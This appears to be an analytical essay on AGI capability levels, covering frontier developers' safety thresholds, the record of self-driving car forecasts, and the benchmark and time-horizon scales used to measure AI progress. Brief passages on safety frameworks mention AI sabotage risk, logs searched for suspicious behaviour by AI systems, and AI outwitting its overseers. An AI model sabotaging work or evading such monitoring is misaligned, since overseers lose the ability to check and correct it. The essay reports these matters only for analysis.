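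Google also recommends security levels for protecting a model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run it. It recommends level 2+ for models that could help with weapons, hacking or manipulation, level 3 for those that could accelerate AI research, and level 4 for those that could fully automate it. The levels don't rank the dangers by severity. Biological weapons could be catastrophic, but Google recommends only 2+ for them because it expects the people who would gain most from a model's help to lack the means for a sophisticated theft.

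OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before a High model is released. A Critical model needs them during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to use.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out its evidence, safeguards and view on whether a model has crossed a threshold. For models that could help people with basic training make known weapons, it maintains ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests, special access for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters. If AI research becomes largely automated, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems.

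### Crossing a threshold on suspicion

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI hadn't shown that Astra could do either. It still paused any internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

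Acting on a suspicion can be perfectly reasonable. Let *p* be the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, *L* the expected loss if it does and has no safeguards, and *C* the cost of safeguards that would prevent the loss. The safeguards are worth having if

*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

If a dangerous capability would cause a loss 200 times the cost of safeguards, a developer should adopt them whenever the probability that a model has the capability exceeds 0.5%. Few tests could lower the probability that far for an open-ended ability like hacking. By contrast, a developer that claims to have reached AGI should have to prove it, because it may profit from the announcement.

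The drawback is that "reached" can then mean either that tests demonstrated the ability or that they did not rule it out. A precautionary declaration is therefore not proof of what a model can do, and two models in the same category may have very different abilities.

A developer can also act without declaring a threshold crossed. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold its policy then used for AI research. But the company said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it wanted, so it published a report on the model's risk of sabotage.

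### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors in a November securities filing that it had met its current threshold for automated research "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't appear to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one way to meet the threshold depends on the pace of progress rather than on any single model.

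On this route, AI capabilities must improve twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without that help. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9² = 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year, not 18-fold. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling, and likely that progress will accelerate further.

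Anthropic has revised this threshold repeatedly. In April 2026 it clarified that it meant twice the progress, not twice the productivity of researchers. In July it decided that steady or slowing progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, but Anthropic concedes that it has "proven difficult to operationalize".

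METR, an outside evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that the private version of Anthropic's figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times by METR's calculation, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". The shortfall of 0.03 from the threshold is probably too small to matter much when the researchers also disagree about how to interpret the data.

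The public can't check the calculation. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, which is more outside scrutiny than OpenAI's five levels or DeepMind's grid received. Google's policy gets less outside scrutiny than Anthropic's, and the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google for relying on internal judgement.

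### How firmly the policies bind

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said of the recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Google makes a similar argument about its security recommendations, which it expects to achieve little unless all leading developers adopt them.

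The argument is plausible, but it makes the threshold a weaker commitment. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In a close race, that condition may never be met. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December, after its announcement to investors. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report that is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the research threshold. Since the November decision was based on future models, it isn't clear that this requirement applies yet, and Anthropic told investors it was still evaluating the implications.

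OpenAI's experience is better evidence that thresholds can change what a company does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, while its largest planned training run remained on hold. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing power the monitored models used. But OpenAI was responding to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face as well as to the suspicion about Astra. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out in 2025 that the framework still didn't specify responses to Critical capability, and OpenAI defined many of the new controls in the weeks after the incident. It has promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment.

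Separate thresholds can also miss a danger that nobody has listed, and adding categories helps only after somebody has thought of them. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework applies only to specific threats OpenAI can name and measure.

### A limit on general capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each further threshold. These limits wouldn't depend on naming each threat, and could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

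They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words or word pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published the company's scores.

In effect, the proposal attaches consequences to a general capability scale. This could suit the danger that concerns Altman and Brockman most, since a system's ability to outwit its overseers may depend on many skills. But it would be a poor replacement for thresholds on weapons or hacking. The biology model in the earlier example might predict ordinary text so badly that no limit would apply to it. Further training or better tools could also make a chatbot much more dangerous without improving its perplexity. Perplexity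 also doesn't measure how far a system exceeds people, unless people do the same guessing task.

Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is closer to the danger than a text-prediction score, but somebody would have to establish at which score people can no longer monitor models effectively. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Without those details, their proposal would bind developers even less than the existing policies, which at least name the abilities that call for action.

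## Forecasting with levels: the record of self-driving cars

Most forecasts about AGI levels are for dates that haven't arrived yet. Forecasts about the SAE driving levels have been reaching their target dates since 2020, so self-driving cars provide the longest record of how forecasts of numbered levels turn out. A Level 3 car needs a person ready to take over, a Level 4 car doesn't within its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to drive in), and a Level 5 car doesn't under any conditions.

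### Ten promises and what became of them

In 2016 much of the car industry chose 2021 as its target date for automated driving. BMW, Intel and the chip designer Mobileye said they would put it into series production by then. BMW Group (2016) described a progression from "eyes off" (Level 3) through "mind off" (Level 4) to "driver off" (Level 5), with fleets for ride-sharing in cities. BMW later named its iNext as the first Level 3 model, according to Motor1's *BMW Details Plan For Fully Automated Driving By 2021*.

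Six weeks after BMW's announcement, Ford announced plans to produce a Level 4 car in high volume for ride-hailing in 2021, with no steering wheel or pedals. Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016) includes the press release. The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands* reported that Volvo was also aiming for 2021.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promised more autonomy, and sooner. In April 2019 he said Teslas would be capable of Level 5 without a "geofence" (a boundary outside which a car won't drive itself), according to Top Gear (2019). He expected robotaxis in 2020 if regulators approved, Reisinger (2019) reported in *3 Takeaways From Tesla’s Autonomy Day Event*. In July 2020 he was still confident of having "the basic functionality for level five autonomy" that year, according to the BBC's *Elon Musk says full self-driving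 Tesla tech 'very close'*.

*Automated and Connected Driving* (2024), a review of research and industry plans, adds some less famous promises, including driverless trucks from TuSimple and Level 3 cars from Honda and Mercedes.

| Who and when | Promise | Conditions stated | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW, 2016–17 | Level 3 series car in 2021 | None | 2024, more than two years late |
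| BMW, Intel and Mobileye, 2016 | "Driver off" (Level 5) fleets by 2021 | Motorways and cities | Not yet |
| Ford, 2016 | Level 4 ride-hailing in 2021 | High volume, no area named | Not yet |
| Tesla, April 2019 | Level 5 in 2020 | Anywhere, if regulators approved | Not yet |
| Tesla, July 2020 | "Basic functionality" for Level 5 in 2020 | None | Not yet |
| Honda, 2020 | Level 3 by March 2021 | Congested motorways in Japan | On time, with 100 cars for lease |
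| Mercedes-Benz, 2020 | Level 3 in 2021 | German motorways, up to 60 km/h | May 2022, about five months late |
| TuSimple, 2021 | Level 4 trucks by 2024 | Trucks only | Not yet; the company left the US market |
| Tesla, July 2023 | Level "four or five" in 2023 | None | Level 4 taxis in January 2026, two years late |
| Tesla, January 2025 | Paid rides without supervision in June 2025 | Austin, Texas | January 2026, seven months late |

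One of the ten promises came true on time, four came true late and five haven't come true. The late ones were between five months and a little over two years late, and the unfulfilled ones are about two to six years overdue. All three Level 3 promises came true, as did two of the four at Level 4, but none of the three at Level 5 has. BMW could dispute one of the misses, since its statement mentioned only an "opportunity for self-driving fleets by 2021".

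Honda made its promise about four months ahead and BMW made its promise five years ahead. The short forecasts may have done better because they were short, which makes the pattern by level less informative.

The set is also small and not a random sample. Musk made four of the ten promises, and has made more than 30 dated predictions about Tesla's autonomy since 2013. Counting all of them would produce a very low success rate that mostly reflected his record. Cautious companies seldom publicize what they don't expect to achieve, and a kept promise as small as the one about 100 leased Hondas is easy to forget. A fair study would collect every dated forecast before looking at any outcomes.

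### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane found it hard to imagine a computer handling a left turn against oncoming traffic. Google announced in 2010 that its test cars were driving on public roads.

Ford's optimism about self-driving cars turned to pessimism. In October 2022 it stopped funding Argo AI, the self-driving company it backed with Volkswagen. Fortune (2022) quoted Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, as saying that "profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off". According to MarketBeat's *Ford Motor Q3 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*, Ford told investors that the world had spent more than $100 billion on Level 4 without finding a profitable business model, and that Ford would concentrate on Level 3 and advanced Level 2 systems.

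Four years later, driverless taxis operate at scale, so Farley was wrong about that part unless four years counts as "a long way off". He may still be right about profit. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo, its driverless taxi company, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). The division also includes other ventures, so these figures don't show Waymo's own loss. Ford's supposedly nearer goal has also proved distant. Just Auto reports that Ford plans its first Level 3 system for 2028.

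Other pessimistic forecasts can't be checked yet. Five experts interviewed for *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025) thought Level 5 would still be unavailable in 2050, while one suggested 2045.

### What was on the road in late 2026

Waymo said in October 2026 that it was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. California therefore accounts for up to 70% of Waymo's rides. Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their miles there without a passenger.

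Even the number of cities Waymo serves depends on how a city is defined. When Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, Compton counted 14 cities in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026), while Herger counted 13 metropolitan regions in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (2026).

By November, Tesla was running taxis without onboard supervisors in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida. Some service areas are small, such as Orlando's, which covers 26 square miles. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla still puts a safety driver in every car.

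Carmakers are retreating from Level 3 in private cars. BMW isn't offering it on the facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand (Padeanu, 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*). Mercedes has also dropped Level 3 for now (Autohaus, *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*). General Motors still plans an eyes-off car for 2028, but Stellantis has paused its programme, according to S&P Global.

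Drivers can instead buy hands-off Level 2 systems, which require them to keep watching the road. Mercedes has announced one that works at up to 130 km/h on motorways. Ashby (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*, puts its launch at the end of 2026 in Germany and in 2027 in the US. On the same day, Rivers (2026), in *Mercedes Now Available With Hands-Free Highway Driving In The U.S*, reported that American buyers could already get it.

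### Why the driving forecasts missed

One explanation is that a level does not specify the size of the operational design domain. A Level 4 car might work on a single campus or across most of a continent. Ford did not specify an area in 2016, and IHS Automotive had to explain that Level 4 meant automation in limited situations.

Many arguments over whether a forecast came true arise because the forecast gave a level but no domain. Waymo was running Level 4 cars in the Phoenix area by 2020, so "Level 4 by 2021" was correct for the industry, but a reader who pictured driverless cars everywhere would have called it a failure. The missing domain doesn't explain Ford's miss, because Ford had no driverless service in an area of any size. Musk did specify a domain, which was everywhere, and he was wrong. Jalopnik's *All the Big Claims Elon Musk Made About Tesla's Autonomous Driving Plans* had contrasted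 his plan in 2019 with rivals' limited services in favourable places like Phoenix, and the rivals' approach produced the first successes.

Another explanation, that companies failed because they skipped levels, does not fit every case. Ford skipped Level 3 because it thought the handover between car and driver was too difficult, but Waymo and Tesla also reached driverless taxis without selling a Level 3 car. Fortune described Tesla's plan for its Austin taxis as "a leap to Level 4" from the Level 2 features its customers had. BMW and Mercedes reached Level 3 and then withdrew.

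*三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives the reasons for their withdrawal. At Level 3 the carmaker takes on part of the responsibility for driving, so it must pay for more testing and accept more legal risk. Buyers get a feature that works on few roads, and they seldom use it. A Level 2 system that covers more roads can be a better product despite its lower number, so skipping Level 3 looks sensible.

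A third possibility, that success in one city does little to predict success in the next, was a fair description of the early 2020s but has become less true. Waymo began carrying passengers in Dallas in February 2026 and opened to everyone there about six months later, in August, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). The same step took about six weeks in San Diego and Tampa, from early September to Waymo's announcement of 14 October. Experience in earlier cities probably helped, although Waymo may also have had more cars available by autumn. Denver's service began on the same day as San Diego's and Tampa's, but the October announcement didn't include it. Different roads within a city can also need separate work. In August, Waymo had not yet begun driverless tests on Dallas freeways.

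These explanations all leave out funding. In July 2021, Ford and Argo still planned to launch self-driving cars on the Lyft network in Miami by the end of the year, according to Ford (2021). Argo lost its backers 15 months later. Forecasting that a company will put a Level 4 car into service also means forecasting that its investors will fund it for long enough.

### What carries over to AI

AI software can spread much faster than robotaxis. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that Waymo made this expansion within a week in October 2026. By Herger's figures, it enlarged Waymo's territory by about a sixth. Waymo needs more cars, and more places to charge and clean them, to serve a larger area, whereas an AI developer can offer a new model to customers in most of the world on the day of release. The long gap between Waymo's first city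 and its fourteenth is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI will spread, except where the work involves robots or needs a regulator's permission.

The need for reliability carries over much better. Musk acknowledged in 2017 that making a car work 99.9% of the time wasn't enough, because nobody should sleep in a car that crashes one time in a thousand. An AI level that requires reliable work on most tasks has a similar problem, because impressive demonstrations can come years before the last failures disappear.

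Some AI levels, however, require only one success, and the record of self-driving cars is a poor guide to when those will be reached. The Riemann hypothesis was proved 24 years before the date Terence Tao had speculated about. A forecaster who had added several years to that date because self-driving cars took longer than expected would have been even further off. Before choosing a historical comparison, a forecaster should check whether the level requires one success or consistent performance.

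A developer can also launch a product by the forecast date without reaching the forecast level of autonomy. Tesla launched its paid Austin service in June 2025, the month Musk had promised, but with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. An AI company could similarly launch an "autonomous" agent on schedule but have staff approve its important actions.

### Forecasts stated in AGI levels

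In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, Shah and colleagues found it plausible that developers would build Exceptional AGI, Level 4 on the company's grid, by 2030. That is a reasonable basis for planning safety work, but it can't be scored, because the forecast may have been plausible when they made it even if no such system exists at the end of 2030.

Shane Legg gives a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, a date he has kept to for more than a decade while Musk's dates moved almost every year. A probability can be scored. The Brier score is

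(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Legg's 50% will score 0.25 whatever happens, so this forecast alone can't show whether he is good at predicting AI. It would need to be one of many. People would also have to agree that the event had happened, and Legg's test for minimal AGI includes a search of several months for weaknesses, which somebody would have to organise.

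The best-known AGI questions on forecasting platforms specify tests instead of levels. One on Metaculus asks when a single system will be able to do several things, including pass a two-hour Turing test and assemble a model car from instructions. The system must also score at least 75% in every subject of a large question set and average 90%, so the rule for combining scores is set in advance. But assembling the car is a physical task, which DeepMind's levels don't require, so the forecast can't be used as a date for any level on DeepMind's grid.

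### Rewriting "Competent AGI by 2028"

Two people who bet on "Competent AGI by 2028" could agree on every test result and still argue about who had won. DeepMind's definition, matching the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, doesn't fix the tasks, the adults or the required share, and "by 2028" could mean the beginning or the end of the year. A usable version might read:

**Will any AI system pass the test below by 31 December 2028?**

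1. **Tasks:** The test has 100 non-physical tasks in English, ten for each of the ten abilities that Burnell and colleagues list. An auditor seals the tasks before forecasting opens.
2. **People:** For each task, the testers recruit 50 adults with at least a year's practice in the relevant skill. These people take the test in 2027, without AI tools, and their median score then stays fixed.
3. **System:** One version of a publicly available model attempts every task, with the same software and tools throughout. It gets the people's instructions and time limits, and no human help.
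4. **Attempts:** The system tries each task five times, and its middle score counts.
5. **Pass mark:** The system must equal or beat the people's median on at least 90 tasks, including at least five of the ten for each ability.
6. **Assessor:** A university laboratory, named in advance and with no funding from AI developers, runs the test every six months from January 2028. It tests the top three models on a ranking that is also named in advance. Graders don't know whether a person or a machine produced the work.
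7. **Answer:** The answer is yes as soon as one system passes, even if its developer later withdraws it. It is no if the laboratory completes both rounds in 2028 and no system passes. If the laboratory completes fewer than two rounds and no system has passed, the question is void.

The pass mark of 90 fits the very high share that Morris and colleagues expected. Without the separate minimum for each ability, a system could fail all ten learning tasks and still pass. A system whose true ability exactly equalled the median on every task would pass only about half of them, because chance would put its measured score below the median on the rest. To reach 90, a system must therefore be clearly better than the median at most tasks.

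Several of the conditions would have prevented arguments about cars. The rule against human help would have excluded Tesla's launch with a safety monitor. BMW's Level 3 car would have counted even though the company later dropped the feature. The word "any" means that the first success counts even if it comes from a company other than the one that made the promise, as with Ford and Waymo. The rule for voiding the question matters because a laboratory can run out of money, as Argo did, and a forecast about AI shouldn't depend on a laboratory's budget.

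The organisers could also ask for forecasts with pass marks of 50 and 80 tasks, using the same test results to answer all three questions. If two forecasters gave similar probabilities at 50 but very different ones at 90, they would know they disagreed about how quickly AI's remaining weaknesses will disappear.

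## Whether levels distort the view of gradual progress

A system can improve steadily for two years without changing level, then gain a level in the week its score crosses a cut-off. Critics of level schemes object that the public notices only the change in level. Simple arithmetic shows how large the effect can be for a task with 50 steps, all of which must go right, and a system whose mistakes are independent.

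| Success on each step | Success on the whole task | Result with a 50% pass mark | Longest task it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | Fail | 14 steps |
| 96% | 13% | Fail | 17 steps |
| 97% | 22% | Fail | 23 steps |
| 98% | 36% | Fail | 34 steps |
| 99% | 61% | Pass | 69 steps |

The system's success rate on each step rises by one percentage point each time, but its success rate on the whole task rises by more each time. A rater who reports only pass or fail sees no change until the per-step rate reaches about 98.6%. Multiplying the per-step probabilities makes the whole-task curve steep, and the pass mark makes the steep part appear as a jump in the reported results.

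The steep rise is real, though. For an employer who needs finished jobs, the first system completes 8 out of 100 and the last completes 61. The jump misleads only people who take it as evidence that the underlying skill appeared suddenly.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers had this argument about language models before anyone proposed levels of AGI. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lacked it, large ones had it, and it could not be predicted from the small models' results. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on problems such as three-digit addition until they reached about 13 billion parameters, then did much better. Wei and colleagues considered that the scoring might be responsible for the jump, since a test that accepts only exact answers can hide partial progress.

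Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that apparent jumps in ability can come from how a test is scored. When they scored arithmetic answers by the number of wrong symbols, instead of by whether the whole answer was right, a sudden jump in performance became a smooth rise. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. They also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

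In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tests, models scored no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain value. Some of these thresholds remained under smoother scoring, so harsh scoring explains many of the jumps but probably not all of them.

The choice of test matters as well as the scoring rule. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty:

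| Model's ECI score | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A ten-point gain in general capability looks gradual on WeirdML but dramatic on ARC-AGI, so a rater who set the pass mark at 60% would report a breakthrough on ARC-AGI and no change on WeirdML.

### Steps of unequal size

Numbered levels also invite people to assume that the steps are about equally large. On Google DeepMind's grid they almost certainly aren't. If skill at a task follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the distances between the cut-offs in standard deviations are:

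| Step on DeepMind's grid | Percentiles | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Competent to Expert | 50th to 90th | 1.3 |
| Expert to Exceptional | 90th to 99th | 1.0 |
| Exceptional to Superhuman | 99th to the best of a million people | 2.4 |

A system that improved by one standard deviation a year would take about 15 months to complete the first of these steps, 12 for the next and 29 for the last. Levels can therefore make steady progress look slow as well as sudden, since anyone watching only the levels would conclude that progress had stalled near the top.

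The size of the top step also depends on how many people practise the skill. With 10,000 practitioners instead of a million, the best of them is only about 1.4 standard deviations above the 99th percentile, so a system could become Superhuman at a rare craft with much less improvement than it would need at chess. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in their sample in every faculty. One exceptional volunteer could raise that standard, and they noted that the margin of error on a maximum is hard to estimate.

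Level names may distort judgement further. Henri Tajfel and A. L. Wilkes (1963) asked people to estimate the lengths of eight lines. When the four shorter lines were labelled A and the four longer ones B, people exaggerated the difference between the two groups. Corneille, Klein and colleagues replicated the effect in 2002 and found that it was stronger when people estimated in a unit they didn't normally use. AI capability has no familiar unit, so people could well exaggerate the difference between a strong Level 2 system and a weak Level 3 one. But judging a chatbot is very different from judging a line, and these experiments don't show how large the effect would be.

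### Epoch AI's index

The obvious alternative is a scale without steps. The method behind the ECI comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on a single scale. In the current version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, meaning how quickly scores rise as capability increases. This is the Rasch model with a slope added. A computer estimates all three from the published scores, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models link the tests together.

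The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, five points above GPT-6 Astra and above the earlier trend. They cautioned that this was a single data point.

An index can also show changes in the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The acceleration began in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. A list of dates when models reached each AGI level could hardly have shown this, because it would have too few entries and the size of each step would be unknown.

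Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this. It compares the ECI with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 needn't be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130, because the spacing comes from the statistical model, and fitting a different curve to the same scores could give different intervals. The essay also suggests that the acceleration of 2024 might be partly an artefact, since people design benchmarks with current models in mind. I think the objection to the spacing is correct. It is a reason not to read too much into a five-point gap, but it leaves the order of the models mostly unchanged.

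Near-perfect scores cause another problem. The formula can't produce exactly 100%, so Epoch AI records such a score as 99.9%. On ARC-AGI, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to about 22. Other benchmarks pull the estimate back, so the effect on a model's final score is much smaller than 11 points. Still, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) identifies the choice of cap as a weakness. A single index also hides differences between abilities. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software.

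### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons use a unit that people understand, the time a task takes a person. METR averages the times of the people who complete each task, then fits a curve to each model's results to find the task length at which the model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. The last column of the 50-step example works the same way, and it rises without a jump.

Time horizons use familiar units but are easy to misread. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it didn't have an even chance at every task of that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent at the rest. The times also reflect how long tasks take newcomers to a project, such as freelance contractors, not staff who already know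 it.

The time-horizon scale also has unequal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and would have equal height on a chart of doublings.

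By 2026 there were also too few long tasks to measure the best models precisely. Understanding AI reported that the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. With so few long tasks, the choice of tasks had a larger effect on the results. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%.

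A pass mark can produce a threshold effect even in time-horizon estimates. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) pointed out that if broken tasks kept every model's success rate at or below 98%, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero, even for a model that had improved a great deal.

METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks in November with longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The exponential trend continued on some tasks, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI systems can improve smoothly at software while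 making very little progress elsewhere.

People sometimes combine the two measures to estimate missing time horizons for the most capable models. When the ECI was launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, the 24-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 would make Fable's horizon about 28 times as long (2^4.8), or some 64 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of this kind with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected because METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work, but one this large is a good reason not to present the 64-hour estimate as a fact about Claude Fable 5.2.

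### A continuum from AGI to superintelligence

Google DeepMind has also published a case for treating intelligence as a continuum. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues, including Shane Legg, base their idea of intelligence on the Legg–Hutter score, an agent's average performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more. Nobody can calculate this score. Because it has no natural breaks, they see no need to define exactly where AGI and ASI begin.

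They keep both terms because they define them very differently. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem using 2010 technology. They have no name for a system that matches human experts at everything without exceeding them, which would fall somewhere between the two definitions.

Genewein and colleagues doubt that the arrival of human-level AGI would be a single transformative step. The first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, and if progress continues to accelerate afterwards, they expect a series of large changes across science and technology. They also describe how far more people could become able to afford a system while its capability level stayed the same. If the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four each year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six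 years.

Even if intelligence lies on a continuum, that doesn't mean AI will move along it slowly. Those who use the continuum to argue for gradual progress acknowledge that the Legg–Hutter score rises smoothly with computing power only if the algorithms are ideal, and that progress in real systems may be uneven.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to the goal itself. A scale with AGI near the top treats every system as a partial version of one thing. They argue that the shared term gives a false impression that researchers agree on a goal, that money and luck can make a goal popular without showing that it is worthwhile, and that appeals to "generality" let developers postpone deciding what a tool is for. They recommend several specific goals instead of one, though they credit Morris and colleagues with openly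 examining the disagreements over AGI.

A defender of the general goal could reply that several of the mathematical proofs of 2026 came from general language models, not from programs built for each problem. A rater can also use levels to classify systems without wanting developers to pursue higher ones. Still, companies do compete over ratings, and a continuous index wouldn't stop them. Epoch AI concedes that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would raise a model's ECI above its actual ability. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are arguing against any single scale, whether or not it is divided into levels.

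### When a line is worth drawing

Most decisions have no intermediate options. A company releases a model or holds it back, and a hospital either requires a doctor's signature or doesn't. If a law required an audit of every model with an ECI above 160, the duty would begin at that score even though the index is continuous. The defenders of levels are right about such decisions, provided that somebody chose the threshold because something relevant changes there. DeepMind's 90th percentile doesn't meet that condition, because it is a round number at which nothing in particular changes.

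Levels are also easier to explain. Someone who doesn't know the scale can't interpret a score of "174", but they can understand "works as well as the median lawyer" and notice if it is wrong. Epoch AI's own work shows the value of a pass mark. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's ordinary work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores. A manager deciding whether to hand over the work learns more from that result than from the index. Someone asking how quickly models are approaching the standard learns nothing from it, because all six models have the same result. The critics are right about questions of pace, and a rater can help both readers by reporting how far a system is from the cut-off.

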